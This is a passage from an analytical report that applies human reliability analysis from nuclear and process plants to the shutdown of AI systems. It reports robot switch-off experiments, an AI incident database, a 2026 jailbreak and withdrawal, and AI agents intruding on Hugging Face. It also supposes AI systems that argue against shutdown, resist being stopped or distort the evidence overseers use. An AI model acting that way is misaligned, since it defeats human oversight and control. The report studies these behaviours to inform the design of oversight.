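Because nearly every team at Halden used a different method, the study could not separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), nine teams used four methods, with two or three teams to each method. Unlike the Halden analysts, these teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Four of the plant's crews then worked through three scenarios in their own simulator, although one crew missed the last scenario because of a technical fault.

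For most tasks, the highest prediction was 10 to 30 times the lowest. The spread was largest for the easiest task, an ordinary tube rupture, where the highest prediction was about 1,000 times the lowest.

Teams using the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other, but often reached them by different reasoning. For the ordinary tube rupture, one team calculated error probabilities for 14 steps, while another using the same method did so for only two. In a harder scenario, three teams rated the same crew's workload as high, low and medium. Two teams interviewed trainers about the hardest task. One concluded that the crews' experience would help them, and the other that their training was inadequate.

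Time estimates could change the result even more. For the hardest task, two teams using HCR/ORE, the method based on lognormal response times, estimated the crew's response time at 6 and 8.5 minutes. Forester and colleagues calculate that an increase from 7 to 9 minutes would raise the HEP from 0.01 to 1.

Two teams can also reach similar totals but recommend that a plant spend its money on different things. A team will recommend better instruments or training if it attributes most of the risk to diagnosis, and better switches if it attributes most of it to execution.

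### Quick trips and a late pump stop

The American crews provide some direct evidence on manual trips. When the main feedwater pumps stopped, all four crews tripped the reactor by hand after 29 to 51 seconds, while the automatic trip would have come after 50 to 60 seconds. In the second scenario, three crews tripped the reactor by hand, and the automatic trip came just after the fourth had decided to do so. In the third scenario, the three remaining crews tripped the reactor within three minutes of the radiation alarms.

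The crews therefore decided to trip in all 11 runs. Even if the runs were independent, 11 successes would be compatible with an HEP as high as 0.16. In the first two scenarios, the reactor was about to trip anyway, and the crews were trained to trip early in that situation. Waiting would not have saved any production, so these runs provide little evidence about reluctance to trip.

The second scenario also required the crews to stop the reactor coolant pumps, and they were much slower to do this. The pumps had lost the water that cools their seals, and the risk of seal damage rises after about a minute. The seals took between 7 and 9 minutes to reach 230°F (110°C), and the crews also had to start a small backup pump before then. Meanwhile, a failed electrical panel was setting off many other alarms.

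| Crew | Time to notice the loss of cooling | Time from noticing to stopping the pumps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 6 min 18 s | 2 min 21 s | 8 min 39 s |
| R | 6 min 3 s | 42 s | 6 min 45 s |
| S | 4 min 12 s | 37 s | 4 min 49 s |
| T | 6 min 15 s | 1 min 14 s | 7 min 29 s |

Noticing the problem took 73% to 90% of the total time. Even with an instant decision and a perfect control, crews would have saved only the time in the third column. None of the four crews started the backup pump, so the researchers counted them all as failures. Every method except ASEP appeared to underestimate the probability of failure on this task.

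### Why validation is hard

Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that crews fail to shut down a plant in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. Fourteen crews would each have to complete more than 200 runs of the same scenario, which could surprise them only the first time.

The result also depends on how failure is defined. In the first American scenario, the crews had to isolate a burst tube and control the pressure within 40 minutes, and three of the four missed the deadline. But only one crew let the steam generator's relief valve open, which is what the deadline was meant to prevent. The failure rate is therefore 75% if failure means missing the deadline, but 25% if it means letting the valve open.

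Simulators also differ from real control rooms in ways that affect how often crews fail:

| Feature of the simulator | Likely effect on the observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| The crew expects an emergency and watches for it | Too low |
| A trip costs no production and harms nobody's career | Too low |
| Nobody is in danger | Probably too low |
| Researchers choose confusing faults and strict deadlines | Too high for a typical emergency |
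| The control room is unfamiliar, or colleagues who would normally help are absent | Too high |

Two differences between simulators and real plants matter most for manual trips. Crews in a simulator expect trouble, so they will notice it sooner than a crew several hours into a quiet night shift. A needless trip in a simulator also has no real consequences, which can make needless trips look more common than they are. Airline pilots practise go-arounds in simulators but seldom make them from real unstable approaches.

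These biases don't cancel out in any single test. In an ordinary scenario with a clear alarm, they mainly make crews look better, so the failure rate is best treated as a lower limit. A deliberately confusing scenario gives the failure rate for that situation only. The seven failures in ten at Halden apply to a loss of feedwater with two false level readings, and an analyst would still have to estimate how often that loss and those false readings occur together.

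### Simulator databases

Nuclear operators train regularly in simulators, and two programmes now collect data from these sessions. The NRC developed the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA) with the South Texas Project plant. Instructors use it to record how well a crew performed each task and under what conditions. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute uses its Human Reliability data Extraction framework (HuREX) to count errors and opportunities for error in records of simulated emergencies.

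Collecting data over many years eases the shortage of observations. If 20 crews each faced a similar task four times a year for ten years, 800 runs without a failure would show that the HEP was below about 0.004. But the tasks would have to be similar enough to combine, and a larger database doesn't correct for crews that expect trouble or lose nothing by triggering a shutdown.

A recent experiment shows that such counts need caution. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25%, with a 95% range of 2.8% to 6.4%. That rate is close to the 4% to 6% that the paper derives from past events at nuclear plants.

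However, only six people performed the tasks, about 86 each, and the range was calculated as if every task were independent. Error rates did not differ significantly between participants, but each was expected to make fewer than four errors, so only a large difference would have been detectable. The agreement with past events is also weaker support than it seems, because the error rate depends partly on how many confusing labels and layouts the experimenters included. Finally, these were errors in individual tasks, and a crew may correct such errors before they affect the plant.

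### Credit for an operator in layer of protection analysis

Standards for the process industries deal with this uncertainty by limiting how much risk reduction a company can claim for its operators. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of a dangerous event by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each independent safeguard. An operator's response to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards, and analysts commonly assign it a PFD no lower than 0.1.

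Even that credit applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the emergency, or on another safeguard in the same calculation. Someone must always be present to hear the alarm, with enough time to diagnose the problem and act, often at least ten minutes. The response must be written down, and operators must practise it.

The 0.1 covers the whole safeguard, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the final valve. If the equipment fails on 3% of demands, the operator can fail on only about 7% of the remaining demands before the total exceeds 0.1. IEC 61511 also bars companies from claiming a PFD below 0.1 for an ordinary control system used as a safeguard, and most alarms come from such systems. The British alarm guide EEMUA 191 calls for safety-rated alarm equipment for any claim below 0.1, and advises against claiming a PFD below 0.01 for any operator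 response.

IEC 61511 grades automatic shutdown functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

| Safeguard | PFD |
|---|---|
| Operator's response to an ordinary alarm | 0.1 or higher |
| SIL 1 shutdown function | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 shutdown function | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 shutdown function | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 shutdown function | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

An automatic function can earn a lower PFD partly because engineers can test it and repair any hidden fault. For a single channel, the average PFD is roughly

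PFD ≈ λT/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. If such a failure happens once in 100 years and engineers test the function annually, the PFD is about 0.005. Testing twice as often would halve it. This assumes that the tests find every fault and that nobody has bypassed the function.

No equivalent calculation exists for an operator, because passing one drill does not show how the same person will respond to a different fault. A company could use unannounced drills to estimate the failure rate for one alarm. It would need 29 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1, and 299 to show that it was below 0.01. Many plants could run 29 drills, but running 299 would take years. The 0.1 limit is therefore close to the best a company could realistically support with its own evidence.

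The limit also matters because a low HEP can save money. Suppose that pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years. If the operator has a PFD of 0.1, the automatic shutdown needs a PFD of 0.01:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

If the analyst instead assigned the operator a PFD of 0.01, a cheaper shutdown function with a PFD of 0.1 would be enough. But if the operator actually fails 30% of the time, a rupture would occur about once in 3,300 years with the original design and about once in 330 years with the cheaper one.

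### False precision or useful ranking

Critics of HRA argue that its numbers are more precise than analysts' knowledge justifies. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) proposes simulating whole crews with language models. It argues that existing methods still assign a single error probability to a single operator, and that they treat workload and time pressure as fixed multipliers although both change during an accident.

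The first criticism is overstated, since THERP adjusts for a second operator and Petro-HRA rates teamwork. But the Halden results support the broader point that crews matter. Crews from the same plant, using the same procedures, handled the same accident quite differently, and most methods did not account for this.

Defenders reply that the exact values matter less than ranking tasks by risk and finding the weak points. The evidence on ranking is mixed. In the American study, most teams gave lower HEPs to easier tasks. At Halden, the teams' combined predictions ranked the four hardest tube-rupture tasks correctly, but many individual teams' predictions did not. The teams also tended to rate the second chance to start feed-and-bleed as harder than the first, although the crews found it easier.

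Teams using the same method often found different weak points, even though finding them should be HRA's strength. Thoroughness seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Among the teams using HCR/ORE and related methods, those that interviewed operators and trainers more extensively generally produced HEPs closer to the observed results. One of the two ASEP teams went beyond the method's instructions by studying how each scenario might mislead the crew, and it identified the causes of difficulty better than the team that followed them closely. The method still has to suit the question. The NRC warned in 2006 that a simple time-reliability curve is inappropriate on its own for finding out why people fail, because it treats time as a stand-in for every cause.

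To decide whether a person can serve as the last safeguard, a company needs the absolute probability of failure, not just a ranking. For a clear alarm with a rehearsed response and ample time, 0.1 is a reasonable planning figure, though the simulator studies are too small to confirm it. When instruments mislead the crew or several faults occur together, the failure rates at Halden and in the American simulator suggest that the true probability can be well above 0.5.

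## Evidence on how people stop AI systems and robots

Nobody seems to have counted how often people fail to stop an AI system when they have to, as nuclear operators can for simulator crews that have to trip a reactor. The closest evidence comes from small, mostly old experiments in which volunteers had to switch off a robot.

### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had volunteers play a colour-guessing game for eight minutes with a small robot that could speak and make facial expressions. For each volunteer, the robot gave either clever or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy. The experimenter then told the volunteer by walkie-talkie to turn the robot off with a dial, which the volunteer knew would permanently erase its memory and personality. As soon as the instruction came, the robot begged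 to stay on, and its speech slowed as the dial turned.

Of the 49 people who took part, the researchers analysed 38, having excluded the rest mainly because of a software error. All 38 switched the robot off. The table gives the average time they took, in seconds:

| Robot's suggestions | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Clever | 15.3 | 34.5 |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the clever, polite robot as the pushy one that made poor suggestions. But only eight people met the clever, polite robot, and their times varied widely, so the true average could be anywhere from about 15 to 54 seconds. No one refused to switch off the robot, but this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 8% of such volunteers would refuse.

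In a later experiment, some people did refuse to switch a robot off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, gave 85 people, nearly all students, two five-minute tasks with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. For about half of them, the robot objected, saying it was scared of not waking up again.

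| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who had the choice | 43 | 42 |
| People who left the robot on | 13 (30%) | 1 (2%) |
| Average delay among those who switched it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Because the sample was small, the true share of people who would refuse to turn off a robot that objects could be from about 19% to 45%. Some people said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong.

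The wording of the request may explain much of the difference in results between the two experiments. Both robots pleaded, but Bartneck and colleagues told people to switch the robot off, while Horstmann and colleagues only gave them permission. Some of Horstmann's volunteers said they left the robot on because they were free to choose. This supports giving operators an explicit rule, though the robots, tasks and volunteers also differed.

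The average delays leave out people who never tried to switch the robot off. If a lognormal curve were fitted only to the times of people who tried after the robot objected, it would give a less than 1% chance that someone still hadn't tried after a minute. Including the 13 people who left the robot on raises that chance to about 31%. Time-reliability curves have the same weakness if analysts fit them only to crews who eventually respond.

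People who had decided to switch the robot off often had trouble doing it, even though the experimenter had shown them the button and explained that they had to hold it down. Of the 71 who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help. In the five-condition formula, they had met every condition up to the decision but had difficulty working the control, like the Salem operator who pulled the handle off the trip switch.

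*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) tested whether people also react emotionally to switching off a machine that looks nothing like a person. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm appeared to follow what they were doing. They then pressed its off button. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and 17 of these 20 described the result in negative terms such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded up before the motors stopped, and 3 of 20 described it negatively.

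Oberlender and Erel did not measure refusals or delays, so their experiment does not provide a human error probability. It does suggest that designers could make an off switch less unpleasant to use. But folding the arm up before shutdown takes time, which may be unacceptable in an emergency.

None of these volunteers faced a real danger. A person who leaves a harmless robot on because it sounds frightened might switch it off at once if it were about to injure someone. Switching off the robot also caused far less disruption than stopping a commercial AI service would. Danger would tend to lower the refusal rate and disruption would tend to raise it, so the 30% is a poor guide to either case.

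### Persuasion by language models

The robots in these experiments spoke from scripts, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, can respond to an operator's particular worries and keep arguing. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which people had to switch off a language model that objected to being shut down.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. These results make it more plausible that a model could talk someone out of triggering a shutdown.

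However, the people in the study were not deciding whether to stop a dangerous system. Unlike a donor, an operator may have a duty to refuse, a written procedure to follow, and colleagues who disagree with the machine. An emergency may also leave no time for a conversation. The study does not show how often an AI system would argue against being stopped.

The risk depends on both how often a system objects and how well the objection works. Suppose that a system objects in one emergency in ten, and that people respond as Horstmann's volunteers did. The chance that they leave it running is

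0.9 × 0.024 + 0.1 × 0.302 = 0.052

or about 5%. If it objected every time, the chance would be 30%. A more persuasive system would raise the 0.302, while a clear instruction to stop might lower it. The persuasion study measures neither effect.

### Automation bias and lost vigilance

Before deciding whether to shut a system down, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends despite contrary evidence. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention during long periods of watching for a rare event. Both problems mainly affect the second and third of the five conditions, noticing and understanding.

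In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology, computer science and law to describe what effective oversight would require. They note that overseers can miss incorrect outputs, fail to intervene effectively, or introduce errors of their own. They consider the worst case an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

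One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Suppose that the tool misses 5% of bleeds and a radiologist working alone misses 10%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.5% of bleeds. But a radiologist who trusts the tool may look less carefully at scans it has marked as clear. If the radiologist then misses half of the bleeds that the tool missed, the figure is

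0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

or 2.5%, five times as high. Automation bias is thus a form of dependence, and an analyst who uses the radiologist's solo error rate makes the same mistake as one who treats a reactor's operator as independent of its automatic trip.

High agreement between people and machines is a poor measure of this kind of failure. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, an overseer who approves everything without looking also gets 98% of cases right but catches none of the errors. The relevant human error probability is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer approves.

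As with reactor crews, the share of errors that an overseer misses is hard to estimate when errors are rare. Experimenters can save time by making errors more common, but this gives the overseer a reason to stay alert. An experiment with an error in every ten outputs could badly underestimate the share an overseer would miss in a normal week.

Decades of research in aviation and nuclear power have dealt with similar problems of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues think that the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI systems create new problems, and that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective. An analyst therefore has no settled miss rate to use for someone supervising AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own. Error rates from pilots or radiologists can suggest a range, but the overseer of an AI agent may see far more activity and know less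 about what a normal action looks like.

### Stops in 1,213 AI incidents

Experiments show what volunteers do when a button is in front of them. Perez instead examined reports of real harm in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone. Perez took 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows:

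| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible in principle, but the technology did not exist | 126 |

No stop occurred in 972 of the incidents (about 80%). In the rest, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times, and courts did so 41 times. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Built-in technical cut-offs made only 32 of the stops.

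Most of these stops were therefore very different from a reactor trip. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. That counts as a stop here, but it would be far too slow in an emergency measured in minutes.

The 80% is not a human error probability, because in more than half of all the incidents nobody had a usable way to stop the system. A closer approximation is the share of available stops that nobody used:

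340/(340 + 241) ≈ 0.59

Even 59% is probably too high for a typical emergency, because a database of harms is much less likely to include cases in which someone stopped the system before it did any harm. If people had stopped another 1,000 systems in time and the database had recorded none of them, the failure rate across all cases would be about 22%.

The missing element also depended on the kind of system. For non-agentic systems, such as a program that only scores or classifies people, authority was missing in 87% of cases where a stop was possible but did not happen. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 86%. Agentic systems were stopped more often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems.

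These results provide little evidence about current software agents. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and only 6 of the 30 agentic systems without a technical means of stopping were software agents. Perez classified the system as resisting a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents. One was a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

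### Using language models to classify the incidents

Perez had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read and classify all 1,400 incidents using the same written instructions. Perez set rules for resolving their disagreements and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm.

The models agreed about 80% of the time on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, especially since "no stop" was by far the most common answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. The count of 972 incidents without a stop is therefore more reliable than the division of those incidents into unused and missing stops.

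Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Perez checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification in 5. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the full database probably has a lower error rate. Still, models from rival companies can make the same mistake, just as two operators with the same training can.

The definition of a stop is another source of uncertainty. A security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall in 2016, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over, but did count Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber stopped a continuing programme, which might justify the difference, but the mall arguably did too.

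The finding that authority was missing four times as often as technology depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a legal duty to act. According to the coding instructions, platforms also cannot reliably screen out such content in advance. A coder who gave more weight to that limitation would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

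Perez argues that the overall pattern holds despite these problems, since it also appears among the incidents on which both models agreed. This argument is convincing for the rarity of stops within the database, but less so for the split between law and technology, because both models applied the disputed rule.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Few of these incidents have precise times for each step, but the records of two later cases are more precise. In the first, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same language model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, after a government order, Anthropic withdrew both from all users.

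The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable identify weaknesses in software. In the table, the time of the directive comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the time of the suspension notice from a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the other times from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

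| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon warns US officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials try for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a directive barring foreign nationals from both models |
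| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |

Accounts of the negotiations differ. The company source told Axios that the government gave no details of the threat when it set the 90-minute deadline. Digital Today, citing Politico, describes a request to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours, and says officials waited about an hour and a quarter for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call.

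The government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not order the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic decided to cut them off too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

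Anthropic posted the notice about three and a half hours after receiving the directive, and Axios reported that access was lost more than an hour after that. If the 90-minute demand had reflected a real physical deadline, the stop would have come more than six hours too late. The argument before the directive took up more than half of the time between the 1 p.m. call and the notice.

Carrying out the decision also involved other companies. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to remove both models for all customers in every region, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of the cloud service's notice. Stopping one source of access would not have been enough if another had continued, as with the platforms that supplied Piper Alpha.

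Sources disagree about whether the models needed to be withdrawn. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and later found that much weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's tests support its view of the danger, but the company had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

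The two sides also had different reasons for caution. A needless stop would hurt Anthropic through lost business and angry customers. It would hurt officials much less, but they could expect blame if they had ignored a warning and an attack followed. Under the stopping rule, the two sides could therefore have reached opposite decisions even if they had agreed on the probability of harm.

If part of the stop was unnecessary, that part lasted much longer than the decision to stop. Users went without the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, after training an additional filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before.

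### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

The next month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know where the intrusion came from but could respond anyway.

Hugging Face relied heavily on software to detect the intrusion. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company used a language model to separate important security signals from routine activity, and connecting several of those signals revealed the intrusion. It later used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which would have taken one person about seven 40-hour weeks to read at one minute per event.

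The available dates suggest that noticing the intrusion took most of the time. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, an automatically compiled summary and so a weak source, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected and responded to it "earlier this week". If both are right, the agents were active for at least three days before anyone noticed them, and the company then removed them fairly quickly. The crews in the American simulator study also spent most of their time noticing that the pumps had lost their cooling.

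Hugging Face's decision to respond was probably much easier than Anthropic's. Hugging Face was removing an intruder from its own systems, so it needed no outside permission and had little to lose by acting. Whoever made the decision also needed only a limited understanding of the problem. They could see that they had to act even though they didn't yet know the cause, like the Salem operators who tripped their reactor without realising that its automatic protection had failed.

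In a later statement quoted by Perez, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity, so the outcome can't be used to estimate how well people would have done without the software. It does show that automated detection can help a human team respond to an AI system that acts faster than people can read its logs.

Hugging Face could stop the agents only within its own systems, so if they had attacked several companies, each would have had to stop them separately. Shutting the agents down at their source would have protected every target at once, but someone at OpenAI had to know that its agents were responsible. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face had not established which language model was behind the attack when it first described it. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion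 to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

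## What human reliability implies for verifying an AI stop mechanism

The five conditions for a manual trip apply equally to someone who has to stop an AI system at a company such as OpenAI. Suppose a company runs an AI service and gives one person on each shift, the duty officer, a switch that shuts the service off.

### The duty officer and the switch

Assume that the officer has a 0.1 chance of failing to notice and understand the danger, a 0.1 chance of then failing to decide to stop, and a 0.01 chance of failing to work the control in time. The switch itself has a PFD of 0.001. The chance that the service keeps running is

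1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.199

or about one emergency in five. Some improvements would help far more than others:

| Change | Chance that the service keeps running |
|---|---|
| None | 0.199 |
| The switch becomes ten times more reliable | 0.198 |
| The officer always works the control correctly | 0.191 |
| The officer fails to decide half as often | 0.154 |
| The officer also fails to notice or understand half as often | 0.107 |

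These inputs are illustrative, because no measured HEPs for this task appear to exist. The 0.1 for noticing and understanding may well be too low, given how often simulator crews failed when their instruments gave misleading readings. If it were 0.5, the total would be 0.55.

The calculation also assumes one switch stops everything. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools and other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the model's provider stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If a company cuts the agent off from one tool, the agent's program may try another. No switch can recall a payment or message the agent has already sent.

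A PFD of 0.001 may therefore mean only that the model reliably stops answering. If 5% of emergencies involve activity that the switch doesn't reach, the total probability of failure rises from 0.199 to 0.239. Better equipment would help in that case only if it reached more places.

### What carries over from reactors and rigs

Four performance-shaping factors from earlier accidents apply to the duty officer with little change: time, the cost of stopping, authority and the quality of alarms. An officer who needs an executive's permission faces the same delay as the managers on platforms near Piper Alpha, and one who receives mostly false alarms may learn to ignore them. Gaube and colleagues list similar influences on people who oversee AI, including motivation, available time, the design of warnings and how clearly an organisation divides responsibility. They also distinguish real-time oversight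 from slower work, such as a developer's search for trends across many cases. A duty officer can do only real-time oversight, so someone else needs to look for harms that build up over weeks.

Some HRA assumptions fit AI badly. An analyst normally starts from a list of known accidents, but an AI agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If the agent took a step every ten seconds, the officer would have an average of 37 seconds of warning. The Salem crew tripped their reactor within 25 seconds, but they were reading familiar instruments. An officer who first had to work out what an agent had been doing would probably take longer. Software could pause the agent in the time available.

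HRA also assumes fairly stable equipment and procedures. Reactor operators may train on the same plant for years, whereas Gaube and colleagues point to short development cycles and to AI systems whose performance changes after release. By autumn, a service might have changed so much that the results of spring drills no longer apply.

The third assumption is that the process is passive. Unlike a reactor, an AI may resist being stopped or distort the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. An analyst who borrowed a human error probability from a control room would not account for these possibilities.

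### Is an external stop easier to verify?

Perez argues that instructions and training cannot reliably make an AI system accept being stopped, and so favours building a stop that works whatever the system is disposed to do. A model's output takes effect only through ordinary software, so revoking a password or cutting a connection can stop an action regardless of what the model produces.

The equipment for an external stop is relatively easy to test. A company could trigger the switch every hour on a spare copy of the service. After about 125 days without a failure, it would have the 3,000 successes needed to show with 95% confidence that the PFD was below 0.001. The company could also drill its officers and time them.

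The full mechanism includes the officer's dispositions, which drills measure poorly. A drill that begins with "shut it off now" tests only the control and the switch, which together fail 1.1% of the time in the example. The company could pass 99 of 100 such drills and still fail to stop the service in a fifth of emergencies. A more realistic drill would also test whether the officer notices and understands the emergency, but it would provide little evidence of whether the officer would cut off every customer on incomplete evidence, because stopping the service in a drill has no real consequences.

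Tests of an AI's disposition have a similar weakness. Perez notes that models in such experiments often identify the scenario as a probable test, much as simulator crews expect an emergency. AI is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can run the same model through thousands of scenarios with no memory carried over between them. One study that Perez cites ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. But even that many trials can only give a precise measure of how the models behave in tests.

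The claim that an external stop is easier to verify therefore holds for the switch, but it is much weaker for a mechanism that depends on a person. Another advantage of an external stop is that a company can transfer some of the officer's work to equipment, which it can test repeatedly.

### Automatic stop, human restart

The most direct way to do this is to let an automated monitor stop the service and leave only the restart to a person. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have applied this design to companion chatbots. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the exchange.

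If the monitor misses 5% of emergencies and the switch has a PFD of 0.001, the total chance of failure is about 0.05, a quarter of the duty officer's. But the monitor would also cause needless stops. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95 harmful tasks and 999 harmless ones. A company might accept that if each flag paused one task, but it could not run a service that shut down completely a thousand times a day.

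In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues for limited interventions that allow the AI to resume. One example is a driver who halts a self-parking car while small children walk past. A pause is less disruptive than a full shutdown, so the stopping rule justifies it at a lower probability of danger.

Herrmann also wants interventions to end automatically, so that nobody forgets to return the system to normal. This works for the parked car, but it would be dangerous after an emergency stop, because the service could restart before anyone had found the cause. Requiring a person to restart it removes this danger only if the person investigates properly first. At Salem, the staff restarted the reactor without noticing that its automatic trip had failed.

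An abrupt stop can also do damage. It might leave a hospital without a system its staff rely on, or a database half updated. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy the logs investigators need. An orderly shutdown, or a switch to a backup, avoids some of this harm but lets a dangerous system run longer.

### Permission that expires

A company can also reverse the default, so that the service stops unless someone renews its permission to run. Perez describes proposals to build this requirement into the processors, which would need periodic authorisation from their manufacturer or a regulator. The service would then stop, rather than keep running, if the officer fell asleep or left the post.

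The choice of renewal interval involves a trade-off between needless stops and slow responses to danger. If officers forget one renewal in 1,000, hourly renewals would cause nearly nine needless stops a year. Daily renewals would cause about one every three years, but a danger that arose at a random time would continue for an average of 12 hours before the next decision.

Requiring renewal also doesn't help if the officer checks and misses the problem. With the earlier figures, the officer would fail to notice, understand or decide in 19% of emergencies, and would renew the permission each time. The true figure could be higher, since someone who has approved the same request hundreds of times may stop checking. The method works best if the officer has to examine fresh evidence before each renewal, but this makes frequent renewals time-consuming.

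### Triggers set in advance

A written trigger leaves people less to judge during an emergency. For example, the company might require a stop whenever an agent connects to a computer that isn't on an approved list. If the rule cut the chance of failing to decide from 0.1 to 0.02, the total chance of failure would fall from 0.199 to 0.128.

It would do so only for dangers that the rule's authors had foreseen. If the trigger covered 70% of emergencies, the overall figure would be about 0.15. The rule would also force a stop when an agent had a harmless reason to make the connection. Officers who saw this often might come to treat the rule as unrealistic, as pilots do with go-around criteria.

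A measurable trigger is also easier to audit. Perez complains that AI laws often let the regulated company decide whether it has crossed the threshold for a stop. An outside auditor can check a connection log much more easily than the company's claim that the risk seemed acceptable.

### More people who can decide

With two officers watching the service and either able to stop it, the total chance of failure would fall from 0.199 to 0.047 if they were independent, or to 0.068 with THERP's moderate dependence between them. But the number of needless stops would roughly double if each officer made them independently. If both officers had to agree, needless stops would become rare, but the chance of missing a necessary one would rise to 0.35.

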